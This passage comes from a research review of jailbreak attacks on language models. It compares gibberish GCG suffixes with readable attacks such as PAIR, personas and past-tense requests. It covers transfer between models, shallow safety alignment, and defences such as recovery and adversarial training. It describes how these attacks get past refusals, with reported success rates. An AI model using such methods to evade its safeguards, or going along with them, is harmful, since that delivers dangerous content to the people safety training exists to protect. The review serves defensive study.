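| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting signal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
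| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Each number is the change in the log odds of success for an increase of one standard deviation. On Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 5 percent chance to 53 percent. On Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise a 5 percent chance to only 13 percent.

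The push was the most consistent predictor, and the sideways shift changed sign from model to model. The starting signal is harder to interpret. On its own, it predicted success only on Vicuna. It also overlaps with the push, which is defined as the starting signal minus the final one. If success depended only on the final signal, we'd see the same pattern, with a negative number for the starting signal and a positive one for the push.

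These measurements also come from just before the model answers, so they are close to the outcome they predict. Successful suffixes suppress the refusal signal, which helps explain how they work, but not why some suppress it on many more requests than others.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested whether the relationships were causal by rewarding the optimiser for producing a larger push on Llama 3.2. The success rate rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at the best setting. In a smaller test, rewarding sideways shifts raised it from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Both effects are in the expected direction, but most suffixes still failed.

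Their test of transfer between models covered only Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was the better defended of the two, which may have forced the search to find stronger suffixes. But Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break, so suffixes from any model would probably work on it more often. Testing both sets of suffixes on a third model would separate these explanations. Meade's results give little support to the first one, since suffixes made on well-defended models did not transfer consistently to others.

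### Do similar models fall to the same attacks?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested a much wider range of attacks. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They defined a prompt's strength as its average score for eliciting harmful and useful answers.

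They measured how similar two models were by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in each model. Then

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

If a prompt's nearest neighbours are A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in another, the models share two of the four neighbours, so the similarity is 0.5. This method works even when the models have activations of different sizes.

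The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But similar models often come from the same family, so they may share safety data as well as representations.

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity itself matters by increasing it. They trained one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with the student's own refusals of harmful requests. They never gave the teacher a harmful request during this process. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred better to the teacher. GCG suffixes optimised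 on the student also transferred better, though in two of the pairs their average score on the teacher stayed below about 0.25 out of 1.

This is close to the experiment that Zou and colleagues had proposed, and it supports their suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. A suffix can transfer partly because the model it was optimized on has learned to imitate the model it is used to attack.

Angell and colleagues argue more broadly that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalise. In a later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), they describe transfer as a result of similar representations rather than a "fragile byproduct of safety training".

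The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that Qwen 2.5 7B had been very vulnerable to the AIM persona, but began to refuse it after training to imitate the harmless answers of Llama 3.1 8B, which usually resisted AIM. Angell cautioned against reading much into a result for one jailbreak. Still, the result suggests that imitating harmless answers can carry over some of the teacher's safety behaviour. If so, the student may also pick up gaps in the teacher's safety training, and attacks that exploit those gaps would then transfer.

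A listener at the talk also objected that the same model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond to harmful ones very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation there is more impressive, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. Similar representations may make transfer more likely, but safety training still affects whether the attack works.

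### Shared language or shared gaps?

A readable attack can fail on a model that understands it. AIM never worked on Claude in Wei's tests, and Angell reports that it works very well on only three to six of the 20 open models. All of these models can follow an instruction to play a character, so the difference probably comes from what their developers trained them to refuse.

Even when safety training has a gap, a prompt works only if the model can understand the request. Base64 prompts failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo only because it couldn't follow the encoding. Angell and colleagues find that persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers, and conclude that ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. But a cipher might also fail because the second model can't decode it well enough to give a useful answer. The finding also doesn't show how personas compare with GCG suffixes, which don't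 need decoding.

The form of the input can't explain why readable attacks have an advantage, because GCG suffixes and role-play prompts are both text that any chatbot can receive. It may explain differences between other kinds of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on the input that models share with attacks on a model's internal activations. Both kinds succeeded on the models they targeted, but the internal ones did not transfer to other language models. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this result to explain why jailbreaks hidden in images rarely transfer, because each model converts images to activations in its own way, while text arrives as tokens.

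Two models are more likely to respond in the same way to a readable prompt than to a gibberish one. Models learn from much of the same writing what it means to answer as a character or to discuss history, but a gibberish string of fragments appears nowhere in their training. Gibberish prompts do sometimes transfer, though, as Melamed's "evil twins" showed.

The most plausible explanation is that each model understands the same instruction when it is written in ordinary language, and gaps in safety training determine which models follow it. Past-tense requests, for example, worked on models from several companies, probably because those companies had all left similar requests out of their safety data. A direct test would be to give two copies of one pretrained model different safety training and see which readable attacks still transferred between them. Both copies would understand the same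 language, so any new failures would have to come from the safety training.

### Newer models

Zhu and Meade compared the two kinds of prompt on models from 2023 and early 2024. Evidence about current models is less direct. In his February 2026 talk, Angell said that GCG suffixes don't work well on most current models. He said the most successful attacks use another model to rewrite the request, often with an appeal to authority or education. These were general remarks, not a measured comparison.

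Some readable prompts still work unchanged on many models, as Bisconti's handwritten poems did. Familiar prompts do much worse. In Franco's 2026 tests, fixed templates and encodings almost never worked, while attacks that reworded each request sometimes did.

A readable strategy can therefore remain useful after a particular prompt that uses it stops working. An attacker who understands why a persuasive prompt worked on one model can write a new version for the next. A GCG suffix usually has no strategy to reword, so if it fails on the next model, the attacker has to search again.

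## Do readable attacks show that safety training is shallow?

Many readable attacks are surprisingly simple. A model may refuse a request, then answer it when someone asks in the past tense or tells it to play a character. Whether this shows that safety training is shallow depends on what "shallow" means. People use the word for three different faults, and readable attacks are better evidence for some of them than for others.

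| What "shallow" can mean | What we'd expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety training changes only the first tokens of the answer | A model that has begun a harmful answer usually finishes it |
| Safety training covers too few ways of asking | A model refuses a plain request but answers an unusual version of it |
| Safety training teaches surface cues instead of harm | A model answers harmful requests that lack alarming words and refuses harmless ones that contain them |

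A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a model that can stop a harmful answer at any point might still fail to recognize a harmful request written in verse. Another model might recognize harmful requests however they are disguised, yet finish a harmful answer once someone else has written the first line.

### Safety in the first few tokens

The main evidence about early tokens comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which defined shallow safety alignment. In it, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, which have had only pretraining.

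Refusals tend to start the same way. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with openings like these and let the models continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the results harmful.

| Opening written into the reply | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
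|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who begin with an apology and a refusal rarely go on to help, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

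divergence = Σ p(v) × log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.48. If, a few tokens later, one model gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 and the other gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is less than 0.01. In the real models, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

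This matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(first token) × p(rest of the answer, given the first token)

If training cuts the first factor almost to zero, the model will almost never write the harmful answer unaided, even if the second factor hasn't changed. But it may well write the rest if someone else supplies the beginning. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful output for 42.1 percent of requests, rising to 57.0 percent with 40 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Refusal rates fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent when the reply began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

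The researchers produced this evidence by writing directly into the model's reply without changing the request, so it doesn't depend on either a readable or a gibberish attack.

### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues tried to make safety training deeper with "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 requests. Half the time they left out the harmful beginning, and otherwise they varied its length up to 100 tokens. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

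| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The quality of the model's answers fell only slightly. A judge preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent.

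Some of the gain could have come from extra practice at refusing. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by fine-tuning the same model on the same safety data with only plain refusals. Harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded against that model 75 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 21 percent for the model trained with recovery examples. Learning to recover therefore explains the improvement against harmful openings. The paper doesn't test GCG on either model, so we can't say the same about gibberish suffixes.

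The other remedy is for a different problem. A short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can undo safety training, and Qi and colleagues found that it changes the first few tokens most. With 100 such examples, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six training steps. They designed a training objective that resists changes to these tokens by multiplying each token's training signal by a weight:

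weight = 2 × σ( β × log [ original probability / current probability ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. The constant β sets how fast it shrinks, and Qi and colleagues made it large for the first five tokens and small for the rest. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 1 to 10 percent, the weight is 0.02 when β is 2 and 0.89 when β is 0.1. Fine-tuning can then barely change the opening any further, but it can still change what follows.

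This lowered the success rates of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 2 from 79–91 percent to 4–11 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked, though accuracy on maths problems was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7. The result is more evidence that the first tokens matter, but the remedy protects the existing shallow refusal without making safety training any deeper.

### Why training stops near the start

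Qi and colleagues think safety training is shallow partly because people who write example answers don't normally start a harmful one and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, doesn't correct this. A model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it never gets a low score for what it would have written there.

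Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on how models learn. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the signal is 0.98. Once the refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest. A word with a probability of 0.95 produces a signal of only 0.05, so training changes little at that point.

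They prove this under the assumption that, after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. Training's effect on later tokens is then at most proportional to √(2ε), and it stays small if training takes a limited number of small steps. The same argument applies to harmful answers, which the base model can also continue with confidence.

The theorem needs ε to be small, but in practice it isn't. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities on two Llama base models and found that they rise sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. At that level √(2ε) is 1, a limit that any set of probabilities already meets, so the theorem guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that their assumption holds only in a softer form. An average of 0.5 can still include many nearly certain tokens, so the intuition may be right even though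 the proof doesn't apply to real models.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They argue that a token's position itself affects training. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a training signal from many positions, while the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. If they are right, later tokens should be hard to train even when the model predicts them badly.

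Qi's recovery examples partly test that. Their refusals come after dozens of harmful tokens, where a refusal is very surprising, yet the model learned to produce them from 256 requests. This suggests that a late position doesn't hinder learning much when there is something to learn.

Bach and colleagues support their account by counting "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They found about 45 near the start of the answer in harmful contexts and 35 later on, and take these as signs of incomplete training. But the count measures how the two models differ, not whether training was incomplete. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the models differ at all, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Safety training that successfully makes "Sure" less likely also makes it a base-favored token.

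They got a more informative result by penalising these tokens while Llama 3.1 8B was writing, which cut the success rate of harmful openings from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. The penalty exaggerates existing differences between the two models, so safety training must have moved the later tokens in the right direction, but not far enough. A version that builds the penalty into training cut the success rate from 23.0 to 0.5 percent on Llama 2 7B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B.

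### Harmful text after a refusal

The problem does not seem to be only that refusals are too short, because a model can still produce harmful content when it is well into a refusal. Lyu and colleagues placed a short piece of a harmful answer partway through a refusal, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B went on to produce harmful content more than 75 percent of the time.

They then compared three kinds of extra training on Llama 2. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

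| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 7–21% | 3–6% |

A model's ability to recover from a harmful start carries over only partly to harmful text that appears later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth does not fully describe the fault. A language model tends to continue whatever the latest text is doing, which they call autoregressive consistency. The opening matters so much because it usually determines what the model will continue.

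### Does deeper training stop readable attacks?

GCG, AutoDAN (Zhu) and Wei's instruction to begin with agreement all directly exploit the weakness in the first tokens of the response. Only GCG's prompts are gibberish, so an attack can exploit this weakness whether or not a person can read the prompt.

Readable attacks seem to be better evidence about the coverage of safety training. A past-tense question doesn't ask the model to begin its answer in any particular way, so the obvious explanation for its success is that what the model learned about refusing didn't extend to past-tense requests.

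If this reasoning is right, deeper safety training should help more against GCG than against readable attacks, because a model that fails to detect a disguised harmful request would not break off its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of two models that had been through Qi's recovery training. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | Gemma 2 9B: original | Gemma 2 9B: deeper | Llama 2 7B: original | Llama 2 7B: deeper |
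|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 55% | 26% | 68% | 29% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 76% | 76% | 52% | 8% |
| PAIR | 74% | 62% | 19% | 3% |
| TAP | 90% | 81% | 37% | 13% |

On Gemma, deeper training halved GCG's success rate but had little effect on the readable attacks. On a second set of 50 requests, AutoDAN (Liu)'s success rate rose slightly, from 92 to 94 percent. On Llama 2, all four attacks succeeded much less often after deeper training, and the readable attacks' success rates fell by a larger proportion than GCG's.

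Gemma is probably the better test. Zhang and colleagues report that deeper training made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests, so its resistance may be partly general caution. Gemma's refusal rate for harmless requests containing alarming words stayed about the same (14.0 percent before, 12.8 percent after). But two models are a small sample, and their results differ.

Another possible explanation for the Gemma result is that the training was deep enough but too narrow. Qi's recovery examples all pair a plainly harmful request with the start of a harmful answer, so the model may have learned to recover only when the request is plainly harmful. Someone could test this by training a model on recovery examples built from disguised requests and checking whether it recovers under disguises it hasn't seen.

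### What would count against this

Gibberish attacks don't correspond exactly to problems of depth, nor readable attacks to problems of coverage. Gibberish suffixes do more than change the opening of the response. In the blocking experiments on Gemma 2 2B, most GCG suffixes still contributed to the attack when the agreeing words were already in place. That may be why GCG still succeeded nearly 20 percent of the time after recovery training in Qi's tests.

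Readable attacks may also depend on more than their readable strategy. In Ji's tests, paraphrasing AutoDAN (Liu) prompts removed most of their effect on Llama 2, so they apparently depended partly on their exact wording, as gibberish suffixes do.

The view would be harder to defend if changing only the first tokens stopped readable attacks without making the model more cautious in general. *ShallowDefend*, by Qiyao Ma and colleagues, comes closest to showing this. It treats the influence of the opening as something a defender can use. The model begins each turn by briefly assessing what the user wants, then decides whether to comply or refuse, and only then writes its reply. Ma and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on conversations they already knew to be harmful or harmless, and rewarded it when its last decision was correct.

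They tested it on multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. These attacks are readable, and one of the test sets consists of jailbreaks written by people.

| Model | Safe answers, average of five tests | Safe answers, human-written attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
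| Llama 3.1 8B, with decision | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, with decision | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

The training data contained five types of multi-turn attack, so the training also widened coverage, but that can't be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues trained a version of the Llama model without the decision line, using the same data and a judge model to supply the reward. It did worse than the full version on every safety test, and worse than the original model on human-written attacks. Dropping only the assessment did much less damage.

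When they also overwrote the decision with "refuse", even a model that had only been instructed to use the format, without the extra training, replied safely every time. When they changed it to "comply", that model's safety collapsed, while the trained models mostly stayed safe. So the early decision controls the reply to a readable attack, though training had also changed what the model would write afterwards.

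This is evidence that the first tokens matter for readable attacks, but it is less clear that it shows the same fault as Qi's experiments. The decision line protects an apology from interference, but it also makes the model judge the conversation before answering. A disguised request might get past a model that doesn't make that judgement. The defence also fails the condition about caution, since the trained models refused at least twice as many harmless requests.

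Ma and colleagues also tested depth separately from resistance to readable attacks, by forcing a refusal decision and then supplying the beginning of a harmful answer. Without the extra training, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection. With it, the protection lasted longer in the Llama model but improved only slightly in the Qwen model. The training had therefore made Qwen far more resistant to readable attacks but added very little depth. By contrast, Zhang's Gemma model became better at breaking off harmful answers but hardly any better at resisting readable attacks. The two studies used different attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what we'd expect if early-token shallowness and narrow coverage are separate faults.

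### Do models recognise harm or just alarming words?

The claim about surface cues is harder to test because it predicts many of the same failures as narrow coverage. If a model answers a harmful request phrased in the past tense, it may have had no past-tense examples in training, or it may have had plenty and wrongly learned to associate refusal with a surface cue, such as the word "bomb".

Harmless requests can help distinguish narrow coverage of harmful requests from a reliance on alarming words. In Zhang's tests, Gemma 2 9B refused 14 percent of the questions in XSTest, a collection of safe questions that contain sensitive words. Of the two explanations, only a reliance on alarming words directly explains why a model would refuse a safe question.

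But models' activations encode more than the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues interrupted models partway through an answer and inserted the fixed tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. They trained a linear classifier on the activations at those tokens, and it distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. The same method was consistently less accurate at the last token of the answer itself.

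The harmful training answers came from a jailbroken GPT model and the harmless ones from other collections of conversations, so the classifier might have learned to recognise the source of an answer. It must have learned more than that, because it also caught harmful answers that other models wrote under attack. On Gemma, it cut the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN (Liu), PAIR and TAP to between 2 and 4 percent, and it flagged almost no ordinary answers. It still worked when as many as 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place.

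A classifier can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the models could use it, Zhang and colleagues inserted the same tokens and let the models continue. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3 percent of the time without the inserted tokens and 79 to 94 percent of the time with them, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens, and a similar insertion raised this to at least 90 percent.

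The models evidently recognised that the answer was harmful, but they acted on this recognition mainly when the text looked like the beginning of a turn. This fits Qi's account well. It also suggests that much of the problem lies in the link between recognising harm and refusing, consistent with Zhao, Huang and colleagues' finding that models represent the two separately.

Models don't always detect harm, though, especially before they start answering. The activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt and became easier to separate as the answer grew. A model may therefore miss the harm in a disguised request and detect it only in its own reply. Chua and colleagues found a similar pattern with PAIR, where the harm signal was low before the answer and high during it.

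The ability to recognise harm also lasted longer than the refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the deeper version of Gemma on harmless instructions, and after 50 steps its refusal rate following 100 harmful tokens had dropped from 90 to 10 percent. The classifier still flagged more than 99 percent of such answers after 1,000 steps of the same kind of training. These results contradict the strong version of the surface-cue claim, that models don't represent harm at all. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which the model represents harm but alarming words still influence its refusals too much.

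### Do jailbreaks show misaligned goals?

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that jailbreaks show models haven't taken on the values their developers intended. Inner misalignment means that a model has learned a different objective from the intended one, but one that happened to produce the right behaviour during training.

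The post focuses on extreme cases, such as requests for a nerve agent. Nobody rewarded models for answering these, so the training signal was correct. Companies have strong reasons to prevent such answers, and the models appear to know that answering is wrong. Yet "cheap tricks" such as changing the tense or language of a request have kept working. The author concludes that models learned "narrow proxies" for the rule against helping people do serious harm. If models didn't learn such a simple rule, the author argues, we shouldn't expect capable models to acquire human values by default.

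The evidence on coverage supports the claim about proxies, since models often fail to refuse harmful requests in new wordings, even when they understand them. The inference from proxies to goals is weaker, because a model may habitually refuse requests that look a certain way without having refusal as a goal.

The author argues that jailbreaks are more than a failure of robustness, because the models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. Zhang's experiments show how this could happen without a hidden goal. A model partway through a harmful answer often refuses when someone inserts a few formatting tokens. If it had a hidden goal of helping with the harmful request, those tokens shouldn't make much difference. A simpler explanation is that training attached refusal to the start of a turn, and that elsewhere the model mostly continues the preceding text.

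Another reply, from a commenter on the post, is that a language model can play many characters, and a prompt like DAN replaces the helpful assistant with a different one. The assistant's values may be fine, but the assistant is no longer answering. If so, the inserted tokens might work by bringing the assistant back. The author agrees that it makes more sense to ascribe alignment to characters, but answers that the safety of the whole system is what matters. Developers have not managed to make the assistant dominant enough to withstand realistic attacks.

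The same commenter points out that many attacks give the model a false story in which helping would be right. A model fooled by the story may still have sound values. This explanation could apply to some persuasive prompts, but not to GCG suffixes, which contain no story. It also fits DAN poorly, because the model's harm signal stays high under that prompt. The commenter adds that carefully tuned jailbreaks become much less effective when paraphrased, which would be odd if the story alone made them work.

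A model can comply with a readable attack because it failed to detect the harm, because it accepted an excuse, or because it detected the harm but nothing triggered a refusal. None of these requires a goal that conflicts with its training. A model that worked towards harm in many different situations, without anyone steering it to do so, would be better evidence of a misaligned goal.

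## Does training against one kind stop the other?

Training a model to resist GCG suffixes does little to protect it against attacks that reword the harmful request, such as PAIR, but it does protect against many readable attacks that leave the request unchanged. Methods that change a model's internal activations, or teach it to reason before it answers, usually make both gibberish and readable attacks less successful.

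Results like these are some evidence of why the attacks work, but not proof. If a defense stops gibberish suffixes but not persuasion, the two probably depend on different faults, and if it stops both, they probably share one.

Testing whether training against one kind of prompt stops the other doesn't settle whether both exploit the same weakness. A model trained on gibberish prompts might simply learn to refuse gibberish, which would leave the original weakness open to readable attacks. Even if the training stops both kinds, they may not share a weakness, because the training may have made the model more cautious about everything or suppressed the harmful answers that every successful attack has to produce. So it helps to know how often the trained model refuses harmless requests, and whether the same amount of plain refusal training would have worked as well.

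### Training on gibberish

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to respond properly to the attacks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used GCG to train a model called R2D2, which also appears in the past-tense results above. GCG needed about 20 minutes to make one prompt for a model of this size, too long to start afresh at every training step. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved a few of them at each step, so that the attacks kept up with the model. For each prompt, the training reduces two losses:

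away loss = −log [ 1 − p(agreeing opening | prompt) ]

toward loss = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The away loss is 2.3 when the model gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 when that probability is 0.1. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

R2D2 started from a model with only pretraining, so it has no earlier chat version to compare against. The closest substitute is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and similar conversation training but no GCG training. The table shows attack success rates on 200 self-contained harmful requests, with Llama 2 7B Chat included for contrast.

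| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Human-written templates | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

After adversarial training, GCG stopped working, but PAIR and TAP remained almost as effective. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that such training may need to include several different attacks to protect a model in general.

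As the first row shows, Zephyr answered 83 percent of the requests without any attack, so most of the fall in GCG's success could come from R2D2 learning to refuse these requests at all. PAIR did worse than simply asking on Zephyr but far better on R2D2, because there were now refusals to overcome.

Comparing R2D2 with Llama 2 avoids this problem, since both refuse nearly every plain request. R2D2 resists GCG but is highly vulnerable to PAIR, while the reverse is true of Llama 2. If both attacks exploited a single weakness that the models had to different degrees, the same model should have been weaker against both. This is good evidence for at least two weaknesses, although the models also differ in their pretraining and much else.

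Human-written templates and AutoDAN (Liu) are readable, yet both nearly stopped working on R2D2, so readability doesn't separate the attacks it resists from those it doesn't. Like GCG, they put extra text around a harmful request that still appears in plain words, whereas PAIR and TAP can reword the request. R2D2 may have learned to recognize a plainly worded harmful request whatever surrounds it, which would also explain why it answered 98 percent of past-tense requests in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test.

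Another possibility is that PAIR and TAP do well because they learn from the target's replies. The remaining results are mixed evidence for this. Persuasive rewrites, which don't use the target's replies, kept most of their effect (31.1 percent on Zephyr, 20.7 percent on R2D2). But another attack, in which a language model writes prompts without any feedback, fell from 79.3 to 1.6 percent.

R2D2 also seems to have learned to treat gibberish itself as a reason to refuse. HarmBench includes 100 requests with a passage of background text, and R2D2 answered 48 percent of them without a suffix, 21 percent with a GCG suffix, and none with suffixes made on other models. Zephyr, an ordinary model, answered 86, 90 and 82 percent in the same three conditions. The suffixes had little effect on Zephyr but made R2D2 refuse more often, so part of R2D2's resistance to GCG probably comes from recognising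 the form of the attack.

### Short suffixes and long ones

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the training suffixes need to be. They studied a very simple network that learns a linear relationship from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper bound on its error under attack. The bound depends on

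√(length of the attack) / length used in training

The proof uses the ratio of the square root of the attack's length to the training length, so doubling the training length covers attacks four times as long. For example, training on 10 tokens against an attack of 30 gives the same ratio as training on 20 against an attack of 120. The network in the proof is very different from a chatbot, so the experiments matter more. On five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, GCG's success rate rose with this ratio, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30 percent. The pattern was less consistent for other optimisers.

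One of those optimisers was AutoDAN (Zhu), the readable counterpart to GCG. Training on gibberish cut its success rate to nearly zero in most cases. Both methods try to make the model open its reply in the same kind of way, so this is the closest these experiments come to testing readability alone. The result suggests that an attack's target matters more than whether people can read the prompt.

Fu and colleagues also tried PAIR and DeepInception, two attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception is a handwritten prompt that sets the request inside layers of fiction.

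| Attack and model | No training | 5-token suffixes | 20-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They suggest that suffix attacks and other attacks may work through different mechanisms, because longer training suffixes gave no steady further protection against PAIR. But DeepInception stopped working, and it isn't a suffix attack either. As with R2D2, the attack that still worked was PAIR, which adapts its wording to each request.

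Nearly all of the protection against PAIR came with training on the shortest suffixes, which contain very little gibberish. The models may therefore have benefited mainly from practice at refusing. Training another copy on the same requests without any suffix would have tested this.

### Disturbing the activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did include a model with ordinary refusal training. They were testing a method that attacks a model's activations instead of its prompt. If a stands for the activations on a harmful request, each round of training has two steps:

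1. Find a small change δ to the activations that minimises −log p(harmful answer | a + δ).
2. Adjust the model to minimise −log p(refusal | a + δ).

The first step simulates an attack, and the second trains the model to refuse despite it. This doesn't require finding a prompt that would produce δ, so the training isn't tied to gibberish or to any readable strategy. It also takes far less computation than running GCG throughout training.

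The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last row combines latent adversarial training with a similar method that perturbs the vectors representing the prompt's tokens, so it doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmful opening written into the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Extra refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
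| With both kinds of disturbance | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

Refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate by four-fifths, but PAIR's success rate rose. A likely reason is that this training also made harmful answers less probable. GCG works by making the opening of a harmful answer more probable, while PAIR doesn't need the answer to open in any particular way.

GCG can lose most of its effect even when the model sees no gibberish in training, so a drop in GCG's success doesn't show that training fixed a flaw specific to strange inputs. This weakens the argument from R2D2.

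Adding the disturbances made both attacks succeed less often, and the model still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, so general caution isn't a good explanation for the drop. The PAIR figures are less certain, because Sheshadri and colleagues checked their automatic judge by hand and estimate that, for some attacks, most of the "successes" were false alarms. They also found readable prompts by hand that still got past the trained model.

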